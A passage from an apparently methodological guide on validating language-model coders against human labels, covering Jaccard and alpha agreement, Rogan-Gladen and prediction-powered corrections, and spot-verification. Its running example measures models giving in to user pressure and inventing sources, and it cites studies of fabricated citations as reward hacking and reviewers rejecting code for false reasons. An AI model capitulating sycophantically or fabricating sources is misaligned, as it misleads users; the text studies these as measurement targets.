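All of these methods treat disagreement with people as evidence against the coder. Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Agreement Is Not Quality*. Three trained people and five models applied a codebook of 72 codes to 2,560 messages that teachers had sent to an AI system. Each message could have several codes, so the study measured overlap by Jaccard similarity, the number of codes that both coders assigned divided by the number that at least one of them assigned. The average was 0.52 between people and 0.30 between people and models, which would usually be taken as evidence that the models had coded badly.

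An education researcher who had not taken part in the coding then judged 855 pairs of code sets, without knowing whether a person or a model had produced them. Of these, 555 pairs compared a person's codes with a model's. The researcher preferred one side in 515 of those, choosing the person's codes 265 times (51.5%, 95% interval 47.0 to 55.9%) and the model's 250 times (48.5%). Results varied by model, with Claude Opus 4.8 winning 58.8% of its comparisons with people and Claude Haiku 4.5 winning 37.3%.

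For some codes, the people seem to have missed the same kinds of cases. They agreed with each other fairly well on when a message concerned skills in English language arts (a Jaccard similarity of 0.48). But when only the models or only the people had applied that code, the verifier endorsed 61% of the models' uses and 30% of the people's. For other codes, the verifier endorsed the people's uses more often. In disputed cases of "tiered scaffolding" (adapting support to different levels of ability), it endorsed 86% of human uses and 27% of model uses. These percentages are rough, because a typical code had only 18 disputed cases.

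The study's weakest point is its reliance on a single verifier. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that another expert might have sided with the human coders, and that their results show only that agreement and quality can diverge. A verifier who picked at random would also produce an even split. The differences between models suggest that this verifier wasn't guessing, but having the verifier judge some pairs twice would have been a better test. Blinding the verifier to the source also doesn't remove every bias. Schroeder and colleagues found that people accept plausible labels they would not have chosen unaided, and this tendency may have helped any source that assigned codes the other had omitted.

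Incomplete instructions may also explain some of the low overlap. The people had three rounds of practice and discussion, in which they worked out a shared protocol for borderline cases. The models received the codebook and the people's definitions, but not those discussions. Some of the difference between 0.52 and 0.30 may therefore come from conventions that nobody had written into the prompt, rather than from the models or the people misreading the messages.

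Nakamura and colleagues removed this difference by giving people and models the same instructions and no practice. They divided their 14 studies by whether people agreed relatively well.

| | Alpha between people | Alpha between models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Seven studies with higher human agreement | 0.61 | 0.47–0.64 |
| Seven studies with lower human agreement | 0.28 | 0.29–0.44 |

The last column covers twelve of the thirteen models and leaves out Mistral 7B, the oldest, which did worse. The same texts were also difficult for both models and people. In the first group of studies, the models matched a given person's label about 89% of the time when the other two people agreed, and 66% of the time when they didn't. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like model error comes from ambiguity in the text or the codebook, and that human labels shouldn't automatically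 be treated as correct.

They also rewrote the codebook for one study of whether speakers discussed an adversary's domestic politics. Alpha between the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several models came close to that figure. The people labelled the same texts both times, so some of their improvement may come from practice. Two small models did worse with the longer instructions.

The human coders were the paper's three authors, who had deliberately not calibrated their readings. The study therefore shows that recent models can match educated people working from written instructions alone. The paper says that it doesn't show they can match a trained team.

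Behavioural codes in particular also need careful human readers as their final test, because saying that a model "gave in to user pressure" is a claim about what its reply would mean to a reader. But Liu and colleagues show that human labels need testing too. In the invented study, two outside readers could judge the replies on which the coder and the people disagree, without knowing who gave which label, and the researchers could report how often these two readers agreed.

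### When more than one label is defensible

Some replies have no single right label. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, argue that asking people to choose only one label hides this. Suppose ten people read "You may well be right, so it's worth checking an atlas" and must decide whether the model gave in. Two think that only "yes" is reasonable, three think that only "no" is, and five think that either would do. If those five all choose "no" when forced to pick, the majority label is "no", by eight to two. If they all choose "yes", it is "yes", by seven to three. The people's views are the same in both cases, but a coder that answers "yes" looks wrong in the first and right in the second.

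Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting people select every label they consider reasonable. In this example, seven people would accept "yes" and eight would accept "no", so neither answer would count heavily against the coder. Guerdan and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, and found that the usual method could select a model that performed up to 34% worse than the one selected by allowing for several reasonable labels. Toxicity depends more on the reader than most behavioural codes do, so the effect should usually be smaller in a study like the invented one. That study's rubric also already lets people code many of the doubtful replies as "neither".

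Researchers can carry the remaining ambiguity through to the results instead of forcing a ruling on every reply. Nakamura and colleagues calculate the lowest and highest rates that the doubtful texts allow. Let $\hat{Y}_i$ be 1 if the coder marks reply $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and let $u_i$ be 1 if both labels are defensible. For $N$ replies, and if the coder is right about all the clear ones, the rate $\theta$ lies between these bounds:

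$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1-u_i)\hat{Y}_i \;\le\; \theta \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[(1-u_i)\hat{Y}_i + u_i\right]$$

The lower bound counts every ambiguous reply as not giving in, and the upper bound counts every one as giving in. Nakamura and colleagues use disagreement among several models to predict which texts are ambiguous, then adjust the bounds with human judgements on a random subset, so people don't have to read the whole set. They advise people to treat a text as ambiguous whenever they can't rule out the other label, because overlooking ambiguous texts would make the range too narrow.

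Suppose that 50 of A's 300 marked replies are ambiguous, along with 30 of its unmarked ones. A's rate is then between 25% and 33%. For B, 20 marked and ten unmarked replies are ambiguous, which gives 18% to 21%. If the researchers count every ambiguous reply as giving in, A's rate is 12 points higher than B's. If they count every one as holding firm, it is seven points higher. Even if they count A's ambiguous replies as holding firm and B's as giving in, A's rate is still four points higher.

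## Correcting the rates with the human labels

Researchers can use the human labels both to test the model coder and to correct the rates it produces. The correction is still needed when agreement is good, because agreement figures count false marks and missed cases together as errors, while the error in a rate depends on how far the two cancel out.

Ravikumar (2026), in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, asked four models to recommend films, toys and local businesses, and measured how often the recommended titles were missing from the shop's or site's catalogue. Ravikumar compared six candidate methods of matching titles to the catalogue with 201 human judgments. A common text-matching rule scored nearly as well as a model coder, with an F1 of 0.86 against 0.90. But for toys, the rule overestimated the share of titles in the catalogue by 28 points, while the model coder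 underestimated it by 1 point. Across all three catalogues, the model coder made 24 mistakes, 16 in one direction and 8 in the other, which partly cancelled out and left its overall rate only 4 points off.

Significance tests don't check whether the errors that remain after this cancelling are the same for both subject models. They allow for chance in which replies the researchers collected, but they treat every label as correct. In the invented study, the gap of 10 points between A and B has a standard error of 1.9 points. If the models were equal, a standard test would put the chance of a gap this large at less than one in a million. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports a false finding that looked highly significant, even though the model coder had reached "substantial agreement" with people. The researchers had followed good practice, using several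 coders, a separate validation set and two people to score a random subset. The paper concludes that nobody should run significance tests directly on a model coder's raw scores.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

The oldest correction in common use comes from Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. Let $\theta$ be the true rate of a behaviour, $p$ the rate the coder reports, and $Se$ and $Sp$ the coder's sensitivity and specificity. The replies that the coder marks are the true cases it catches plus the clean replies it marks wrongly:

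$$p = \theta\,Se + (1-\theta)(1-Sp)$$

Collecting the terms in $\theta$ gives $p = \theta(Se + Sp - 1) + (1 - Sp)$, and so

$$\theta = \frac{p + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

The numerator subtracts the share of replies the coder would mark even if none had given in. The denominator, Youden's $J$, is the probability that the coder marks a true case minus the probability that it marks a clean reply. It is 1 for a perfect coder and 0 for one that guesses.

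In the earlier example of random errors, the coder's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.90 for A and for B. The corrected rates are

$$\theta_A = \frac{0.30 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 25\%, \qquad \theta_B = \frac{0.20 + 0.90 - 1}{0.90 + 0.90 - 1} = 12.5\%$$

and the gap widens from 10 points to 12.5. Now suppose that sensitivity is 0.90 for both models, but specificity is 0.88 for A and 0.98 for B, perhaps because A's polite openings mislead the coder. Then

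$$\theta_A = \frac{0.30 + 0.88 - 1}{0.90 + 0.88 - 1} = 23.1\%, \qquad \theta_B = \frac{0.20 + 0.98 - 1}{0.90 + 0.98 - 1} = 20.5\%$$

and only 2.6 points of the gap are left. The coder's labels are the same in both cases, so nothing in them could tell the researchers which correction to apply.

Pooling the human labels for both models gives more cases for each error rate, but it treats the coder's error rates as the same for both models. In the second example, the coder wrongly marks 108 of the two models' 1,564 clean replies, for a pooled specificity of 0.93.

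| Specificity used | Model A | Model B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.0% | 20.0% | 10.0 |
| 0.88 for A, 0.98 for B | 23.1% | 20.5% | 2.6 |
| 0.93 for both | 27.7% | 15.7% | 12.0 |

The pooled correction moves the gap further from the truth than no correction at all. This follows from the formula. If both models have the same $Se$ and $Sp$, the corrected gap is

$$\theta_A - \theta_B = \frac{p_A - p_B}{J}$$

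Since $J$ is at most 1 for any useful coder, a shared correction can widen a gap between subject models but never shrink or reverse it, even if the coder's errors caused all of it. Researchers therefore have to estimate the error rates separately for each subject model.

When a minority of replies show a behaviour, the corrected rate depends more on specificity than on sensitivity. In the second example, lowering A's specificity by one point lowers its corrected rate by about one point, while lowering its sensitivity by one point raises the rate by only 0.3 points. The human sample therefore needs plenty of replies without the behaviour as well as true cases.

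The researchers know $Se$ and $Sp$ only from the human sample, and the interval around the corrected rate must allow for that. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance as

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + (1-\theta)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + \theta^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of replies the coder labelled, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of clean replies and true cases in the human sample. Running the coder on more replies shrinks only the first term. In the paper's example of a coder with a sensitivity of 0.90, a specificity of 0.70 and a reported rate of 30%, people have to label about 200 responses to get an interval less than 10 points wide, however many the coder labels. When the paper simulated this coder with 1,000 responses and 200 human labels, intervals based on the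 raw labels almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, reaches a corrected rate without estimating sensitivity or specificity. For a simple rate it has three steps.

1. People code a random sample of a subject model's replies.
2. On that sample, the researchers subtract the people's rate from the coder's rate. The difference is the coder's net error.
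3. They subtract the net error from the coder's rate on the replies that people did not read.

If the people read $m$ replies, $Y_j$ is their label for reply $j$ and $\hat Y_j$ the coder's, and $\hat p$ is the coder's rate on the unread replies, then

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}} = \hat p - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat Y_j - Y_j)$$

Suppose that people code a random 200 of A's 1,000 replies and mark 54 as giving in (27%). The model coder marks 68 of the same replies (34%), so its net error is 7 points. It marks 232 of the other 800 (29%), and subtracting the 7 points gives a corrected rate of 22%. The human labels alone would have given 27%. The corrected rate is lower because the model coder marked a larger share of the 200 replies than of the other 800, which indicates that the sample happened to include a larger share of capitulations.

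The interval combines uncertainty from two sources:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\theta_{\text{PPI}}) = \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{s_d^2}{m}$$

Here $n$ is the number of unread replies and $s_d^2$ is the variance of the differences between the coder's labels and the people's. If the coder wrongly marked 19 of the 200 replies and missed 5, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 28%. More than two thirds of the estimate's variance comes from the human-labelled sample, so even if the coder labelled a million further replies, the interval would still be 22% plus or minus 4.7 points.

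A refinement called PPI++ lets the researchers decide how much weight to give the coder. It starts from the people's rate and adjusts it by some fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the coder's rates on the unread and read replies:

$$\hat\theta_{\text{PPI++}} = \bar Y + \lambda(\hat p - \hat p_{\text{read}})$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives ordinary PPI, and setting $\lambda = 0$ uses only the human labels. In the example, $\lambda = 0.6$ gives 27% + 0.6 × (29% − 34%) = 24%. A program chooses $\lambda$ to minimize the variance, so $\lambda$ is close to zero when the coder does little better than guessing.

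PPI requires the language model's average coding error to be the same on the replies people read as on the replies they didn't read. Choosing the replies people read at random from each subject model meets this requirement. The language model can make more errors on some kinds of reply than on others, as long as the sample contains each kind in proportion to how often it occurs.

### Design-based supervised learning

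The sample planned for the invented study is not in proportion, because the researchers draw 100 marked and 100 unmarked replies from each model. Design-based supervised learning, which Egami and colleagues introduced for research with text data, allows for such samples. It gives each reply an adjusted score, and the researchers analyse the scores in place of the labels. In its simplest form the score is

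$$\tilde Y_i = \hat Y_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - \hat Y_i)$$

where $R_i$ is 1 if people read the reply and 0 if they didn't, and $\pi_i$ is the chance that the reply had of being chosen. An unread reply keeps the coder's label. When people overrule the coder, the program multiplies the correction by the reply's weight, which is $1/\pi_i$. A's marked replies have a weight of 3, so a false mark there gets a score of 1 − 3 = −2. No single score is meaningful, but their average is the corrected rate.

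Suppose the human coders find 31 false marks among A's 100 marked replies and 8 among B's, plus three missed cases among each model's unmarked replies.

| | Coder's marks | False marks × weight | Missed cases × weight | Corrected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 300 | 31 × 3 = 93 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 228 |
| Model B | 200 | 8 × 2 = 16 | 3 × 8 = 24 | 208 |

The corrected rates are 22.8% and 20.8%. The gap of 2.0 points has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so its 95% interval runs from −3.4 to 7.4. The p-value rises from less than one in a million to about 0.47.

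The average can also be used in a regression, such as one that includes each question's topic. According to *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025), the method gives valid results however biased the model's coding is, as long as the researchers know each text's chance of being selected for human coding and no chance is zero. A study that checks only the marked replies fails the second condition, because the other replies have no chance of being selected.

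### How the corrections compare

The choice between Rogan-Gladen and PPI depends partly on where the human labels came from. Rogan-Gladen requires the model's sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the human-labelled sample as in the study, but the rate of the behaviour can differ. PPI requires the model's net error to be the same in both, and the net error changes with the rate of the behaviour.

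Suppose the researchers reuse human labels from an earlier study in which half the replies gave in, and that the coder's sensitivity and specificity are 0.90 in both studies. In the earlier study, the coder's misses and false marks cancelled out, so PPI would subtract nothing and leave A's rate at 30%. Rogan-Gladen would correctly give 25%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* recommends Rogan-Gladen for this reason, and its simulations show PPI's estimate moving further from the true rate as the two sets of responses become less alike.

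PPI is more precise than Rogan-Gladen when the human sample is a random draw from the study's own replies. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI has lower variance in large samples unless the language-model coder is perfect, and that for yes-or-no labels, no standard method improves on PPI++. If people code a random 200 of each model's 1,000 replies and the language-model coder's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.90, the paper's formulas give the following standard errors.

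| Method | Model A, true rate 25% | Model B, true rate 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.1 points | 2.3 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |
| PPI | 2.7 points | 2.6 points |
| PPI++ | 2.3 points | 1.9 points |

With PPI++, the 200 human labels give an estimate about as precise as 370 human labels alone would give for A, and 310 for B. Rogan-Gladen does worse than using the 200 human labels alone, even though the model coder is right 90% of the time. Ordinary PPI also does worse than the human labels alone for B.

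The differences between the methods grow as coders get weaker, because Rogan-Gladen divides by $J$. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used the votes on about 45 comparisons per pair of models to correct two coders, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, whose $J$ was between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals were 76 to 96 points wide with Rogan-Gladen, which excludes almost no values, and 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++. By the usual formula, 45 human votes alone give an interval of about 25 points, so with coders this weak even the best correction seems to have been no more precise than the human votes alone.

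### When a correction breaks down

The Rogan-Gladen correction can also produce impossible rates. When Ravikumar used it to correct four models' shares of recommended films missing from the catalogue, three came out below zero. Ravikumar attributes this to having human labels for only three missing films, too few to estimate how often the coder recognised one. The paper's error figures suggest that the false-mark rate, the share of catalogued films wrongly marked as missing, also contributed. The coder apparently made one mistake on the 43 films that people checked, marking one of the 40 catalogued films as missing, which gives a false-mark rate of 2.5%. The models' raw rates were 0.6%, 1.2%, 2.0% and 2.7%, so subtracting 2.5 points takes the first three below zero.

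A negative corrected rate means that false marks at the estimated rate could account for every mark the coding model made. It would be wrong to round it up to zero and report that the behaviour never occurred. Ravikumar kept the raw rates as the main result. For a rare code, researchers can report the upper end of the corrected interval and have people read more of the marked replies, which may be few enough to check in full.

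Sharing a calibration between subject models can produce a confident wrong answer, which is worse than an unstable one. Fiedler applied several corrections to the two small models, Gemma and Qwen, in biology, where a coder had reversed their order, and in maths, where they were almost equally accurate. The next table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals and Mistral Large as the coder.

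| Method | Maths, true gap +0.3 | Biology, true gap +4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw labels | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 (−17.6 to 8.1) | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) |
| PPI++, separate samples | −0.9 (−8.4 to 5.9) | 14.9 (5.9 to 23.7) |

The shared correction divided a false gap by $J$, which roughly doubled the gap in maths and more than doubled it in biology. Using separate error rates removed the false confidence but made the intervals too wide to be useful, even with twice as many human labels as PPI++ had in this comparison. PPI++ did well in maths. In biology it found the right direction but overstated the gap, and its interval excluded the true value. The coder's $J$ for Gemma's biology answers was only 0.09, so PPI++ relied mostly on the human-labelled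 questions, which may by chance have shown a wider gap than the rest.

Sharing a correction across models is safe only if the coder's error rates are the same for every model, and testing this requires human labels for each model's responses. Fiedler recommends reporting the difference in $J$ between the models with its interval. If the interval excludes zero, the models shouldn't share a correction. An interval that includes zero isn't enough to justify sharing, since in maths it ran from −0.25 to 0.02 and the shared correction still produced a false difference. Two models can also have the same $J$ but different error rates, so it is better to compare sensitivity and specificity separately. For example, a sensitivity of 0.90 with a specificity of 0.88 gives a $J$ of 0.78, and so does a sensitivity of 0.80 with a specificity of 0.98.

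Fiedler says researchers can share the calibration in later evaluations of a set of models once they have shown that the coder's error rates are stable for those models. A new model needs its own check. PPI can't avoid this requirement, because PPI++ with shared calibration becomes Rogan-Gladen, as Fiedler shows. In a study of sixty models with ten human-coded replies each, no method can correct every model's rate usefully. The researchers can correct the few comparisons that have several hundred human labels on each side and present the other rates as uncorrected.

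### How often raw labels lead to false conclusions

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) gave an early demonstration with real data in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*. They had 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Trained sociologists had coded 789 of the interviews. Ashwin and colleagues had ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 apply 19 of the same codes, then tested whether the models' errors depended on who was speaking.

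In the sociologists' labels, refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than hosts did. ChatGPT's labels didn't show this difference. Instead, parents seemed to have low ambitions more often when the eldest child was a boy, an effect absent from the human labels. ChatGPT also exaggerated how much more common secular aspirations were than religious ones. It found them about three times as often, compared with about 1.2 times for the sociologists. Yet 91% of ChatGPT's individual labels were correct, mostly because each code was absent from most answers.

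The models are obsolete, and they read machine translations of interviews from a setting that was probably rare in their training data, so the size of these errors is weak evidence of how accurate current coders are. The test is still useful, and researchers can run it by regressing the coder's errors in the human sample on the subject model, the topic and the length of the reply to see whether any of them predicts the errors.

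Baumann and colleagues measured the problem on a much larger scale. They repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 datasets with 18 models and several prompts each, producing over 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take right-wing economic positions more often than Labour ones. For each hypothesis, they compared the conclusion from the model's labels with the conclusion from human labels or other established ones. They call a wrong conclusion "LLM hacking" if it results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not the researcher intended it.

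| | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.2 1B | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found an effect that the reference labels didn't show | 26% | 26% | 26% | 8% |
| Missed an effect | 32% | 32% | 59% | 93% |
| Found an effect in the wrong direction | 4% | 5% | 16% | 4% |
| Overall risk of a wrong conclusion | 31% | 32% | 50% | 53% |

The overall figure averages the first row with the sum of the next two. It falls from 50% for the smallest model to 31% for GPT-4o, entirely because GPT-4o misses or reverses fewer real effects. The two models have the same share of false positives. Random labels produce far fewer, which suggests that systematic errors cause most of the models' false positives.

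Good agreement between the model and the human labels offered limited protection against wrong conclusions. On one task, a model and prompt with an F1 score of 0.93 still had a 50% risk of a wrong conclusion. How well people agreed with one another on a task did not predict the risk. Researchers could also often get a convenient result by choosing the model and prompt. For 94% of the hypotheses with no real effect, at least one combination produced a false positive, and for 68% of those with a real effect, at least one reversed it.

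The 31% probably overstates how often a careful study would mislead its readers. Baumann and colleagues count a conclusion as wrong whenever the two sets of labels fall on different sides of p = 0.05, so it is a false positive if the model's labels give p = 0.04 and the human labels give p = 0.06. The risk was highest near that threshold, at nearly 70%, but remained substantial far from it. About half the hypotheses compare texts that contain a certain keyword with texts that don't, and a coder that reacts to keywords would do especially badly on those. Most of the models are also well behind today's, although in this study, too, high scores on individual labels did not guarantee correct conclusions.

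They also tested how much a limited number of human labels can reduce false positives. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left false positives at 30 to 38%. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced them to about 10%. Design-based supervised learning also reduced them considerably. Confidence-driven inference, a related method in which people read more of the texts that the model has probably mislabeled, reduced them to the intended 5%.

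However, the corrected analyses missed more real effects than the uncorrected mixture did, by up to 60 percentage points. Part of this loss is unavoidable, since an interval that reflects the actual uncertainty is wider and more often includes zero. Baumann and colleagues suggest using the uncorrected mixture when missing an effect would be worse than reporting a false one, for example in a replication. That seems poor advice for comparing subject models. The uncorrected mixture detects more real differences, but it also finds a difference in about a third of the cases where there is none, and readers can't tell the real differences from the false ones.

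### When to use the human labels alone

Baumann and colleagues found that using 1,000 human labels alone reduced the overall risk to about 20% on average, lower than with either correction. This does not contradict the proof that PPI++ is at least as precise as the human labels alone, because the proof applies to large samples and the best value of $\lambda$, which researchers have to estimate from the same human labels. Neither correction in the study was PPI++, and in the smaller datasets 1,000 labels covered up to 70% of the texts, so the models could add little information.

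The correction also helps only if the coder is accurate enough. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* works out when Rogan-Gladen is more precise than the same number of human labels alone, assuming the coder can label unlimited responses. If sensitivity and specificity are equal and below about 0.85, the human labels alone are more precise at every true rate. At 0.90, the correction is more precise only for true rates between 17% and 83%. None of the seven coders in the paper's Chatbot Arena test was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

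A random sample of human-labelled responses is therefore enough when the coder is weak or the difference between the models is large. If A's true rate were 25% and B's 12.5%, 200 human labels per model would give a gap of 12.5 points with a standard error of 3.9, and the researchers could report it without using the coder. The coder helps when it is accurate and the researchers need a narrower interval, or when the behaviour is so rare that they need the coder's marks to find enough cases.

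The researchers should state their correction method before they see the human labels, and they should publish the raw rates beside the corrected ones. Correction cannot make up for too few replies. Even if people had labelled all 2,000 replies perfectly and found rates of 23.1% and 20.5%, the 2.6-point difference would have a standard error of 1.8 points, so it would still be compatible with no real difference.

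## Spot-verifying the headline claims

A study's report can still contain errors after the rates are corrected. A script may have counted the wrong file, a code's name may be broader than what the coder looked for, or a sentence in the summary may have no count to support it. Researchers can catch such errors by spot-verification, in which a person picks out the claims readers will remember and checks each one against the underlying responses and records.

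In spot-verification, the checker starts from a claim and reviews cases that bear on it, usually with the coder's label and quote in view. This finds errors quickly but can't estimate their overall rate, because the cases are selected for their relevance to the claim and seeing the labels may sway the checker's judgement, as it did in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. The estimate of how often the coder errs comes from the blinded subsample, which is drawn from the responses.

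### The procedure

Suppose the summary of the invented study makes three claims: A gave in to pressure in 30% of replies and B in 20%; B made up a source to defend its answer in eight replies; and A tends to apologise before giving in, while B argues first.

1. List the headline claims. Copy every sentence in the title, abstract, summary and captions that states a result, including sentences without a number.
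2. Trace each number to its records: the file it came from, the rule that produced it and the responses it counts.
3. Recompute it by program from the coder's raw outputs, ideally with a script by someone who didn't write the original one.
4. Read the cases. For a small count, such as B's eight invented sources, read them all. For a large one, read a random draw from each subject model.
5. Search the unmarked responses for counterexamples.

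Tracing can reveal mistakes unrelated to the coder's judgement. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) describes 29 patients whom the dataset listed as not having a diagnosis, even though the coder had quoted evidence of it. Failed requests to the provider had duplicated some records. The researchers reviewed the 29 labels and reversed 24.

Recomputing a number can't show whether it measures what the claim implies. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (Ghimire and Damian, 2026) checked 41,090 statements about where files and folders are in the instruction files that developers write for coding agents. A program couldn't find about 5% of the paths, and rerunning it would have given the same figure. After reviewing samples by hand, Ghimire and Damian estimated that only 2.2% were real errors.

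Reading the cases can also change what a result means. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), model coders looked for errors in answers, some of which repeated a planted false claim. The coders also flagged answers labeled as avoiding the planted claim, which looked like false alarms. A reviewer read 25 of these and found no genuine false alarms. In 22, the coder had found a different error, two were mislabeled, and one was unclear.

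### Thirty checks per model

Under the second set of error rates in the previous section, about 92 of A's 300 marks and about 16 of B's 200 are wrong. A person who reads 30 random marked replies from each model should find about nine errors for A and two for B. A difference that large is unlikely to be chance (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.04), so two or three hours of reading would be enough to cast doubt on the ten-point gap.

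The researchers shouldn't use these counts alone to correct the rates, because they leave out the cases the coder missed. The errors are more useful for finding out why the coder went wrong. If eight of A's nine wrongly marked replies begin with "You're right to question that", a program can find every marked reply with that opening, and a person can read them all. The medical privacy study took a similar approach. A blinded annotator checked 300 random outputs and rejected 19 of the coder's 51 positive verdicts. In 15 of the 19, the coder had cited only symptoms as evidence of a diagnosis, so the study's researchers reviewed the coder's symptom-only verdicts by hand.

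Checking ten quotes that the coder chose as illustrations can't replace checking a random sample. A coder asked for good examples will tend to pick clear ones, such as "Sorry, you're correct, it's Sydney," so all ten could be right even though only 208 of the 300 marks for A are correct. Ten marks drawn at random would include about three errors on average, and only about one such draw in forty would include none.

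### When a check finds no errors

A clean check limits how many errors there could be, but the limit is often higher than people expect. If a share $e$ of the marks is wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks find no error is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the largest error share that is still plausible:

$$(1-e)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad e = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 30 clean checks, the bound is 9.5%, so about 28 of A's 300 marks could still be wrong. With ten clean checks the bound is 26%, and with 100 it is 3%. Dividing 3 by the number of checks approximates the bound well except for the smallest samples. The bound applies only if the draw is random and the checker would recognise an error. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the reviewer also read 31 answers that the coders had left unflagged, correctly according to the automatic labels, and found no missed errors. For a random draw,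 this would give a bound of 9.2%. But the review took a limited number of cases from each group, and the paper describes it as an audit of mechanisms, not an estimate of prevalence.

The bound also doesn't cover missed cases, the replies that gave in but that the coder left unmarked. A has 700 unmarked replies. Even if a person also read 30 of them and found no missed cases, up to 9.5% of the 700, or about 67 replies, could have given in, which would bring A's rate to nearly 37%.

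Reading at random is also an inefficient way to find counterexamples. Under the second set of error rates, the coder missed about 23 of A's cases, and a random sample of 30 unmarked replies would miss all of them more than a third of the time. A program can list the unmarked replies that mention the user's answer and not the correct one, for a person to read. Targeted searching matters most for a claim such as "B never invented a source", which a single counterexample disproves.

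### What published hand checks could show

Some evaluations describe their hand checks in enough detail for readers to judge them. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), models reviewed code for computer chips and correctly rejected faulty modules 1,309 times. Two model coders then judged whether the explanation for each rejection named the real defect, and a third settled their disagreements. The coders labelled 50 explanations "spurious", meaning that the reviewer had described a defect that didn't exist. A person checked all 50 and confirmed 48.

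That is good evidence that a model can reject faulty code for a false reason, and that this happened at least 48 times. It is weaker evidence that most of the rejections were well founded, which is the paper's other conclusion, because the person read only the explanations labelled spurious. The model coders also rated explanations from their own families more favourably, by up to 9 percentage points, so they may have missed more spurious explanations from those families. Having a person read 30 random "well-founded" explanations for each reviewing model would have tested this.

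*One note in three* (2026) reports 618 errors in clinical notes written by three AI scribes, programs that turn a consultation into a note. Language models found and verified the errors. In blinded checks, one person upheld 20 of 21 sampled errors, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. By the formula above, even with no rejections in 12 checks, up to 22% of the findings could be wrong, or about 137 of the 618. The two people rejected only one of the 46 items they judged, and the paper acknowledges that they may have accepted whatever the models had flagged. It also cites a vendor's preprint in which unaided clinicians found errors in 6.2% of notes and an automated reviewer found them in 24.4%. If people overlook that many errors, their approval of a note is weak evidence that it contains none.

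A hand check can support a comparison if it covers each group separately. *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation* (2026) sampled 50 claims that a program had labelled "refuted" from each of four agents. People confirmed the label for 46 to 48 of each agent's 50 claims, so false "refuted" labels are unlikely to explain a large difference between the agents. The paper also describes a check of claims that the program had accepted, but the posted text still has placeholders for the results, so readers can't tell how many false claims the program let through.

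### A stage that nobody checked

Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, shows how a failure in one unreviewed stage can change a headline figure. The study tested whether language models invent more citations after post-training, the later training that teaches them to follow instructions. Naboulsi registered the hypotheses and analysis rules before collecting any data. Twelve models gave 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations, and a program looked up each citation in several databases. Any citation the program found was accepted as real, and a model coder with web search judged the rest.

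In a blind check of 50 citations from a pilot, the database search alone matched Naboulsi's labels 46% of the time, largely because it couldn't distinguish invented works from real ones missing from the databases. Adding the coder raised the match to 96%. But 88% of the sample was real, so a coder that always answered "real" would have scored 88%, and the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference between 88% and 96%.

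Naboulsi therefore labelled another 150 citations, this time from the main study and with more fabricated ones. Three of the groups in that sample were:

| How the citation got its label | Labels that matched the blind check |
|---|---|
| The databases had no match, and the coder judged it real | 43 of 45 |
| The coder judged it fabricated | 48 of 60 |
| The databases had a match, and no coder looked | 12 of 20 |

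The unreviewed group did worst. In the pilot, the coder disagreed with 4.3% of the program's matches, below the 8% limit Naboulsi set for trusting them. In the main data, 8 of 20 matches were fabricated (40%, with an interval from 22% to 61%). Naboulsi couldn't establish why the pilot and the main data differed.

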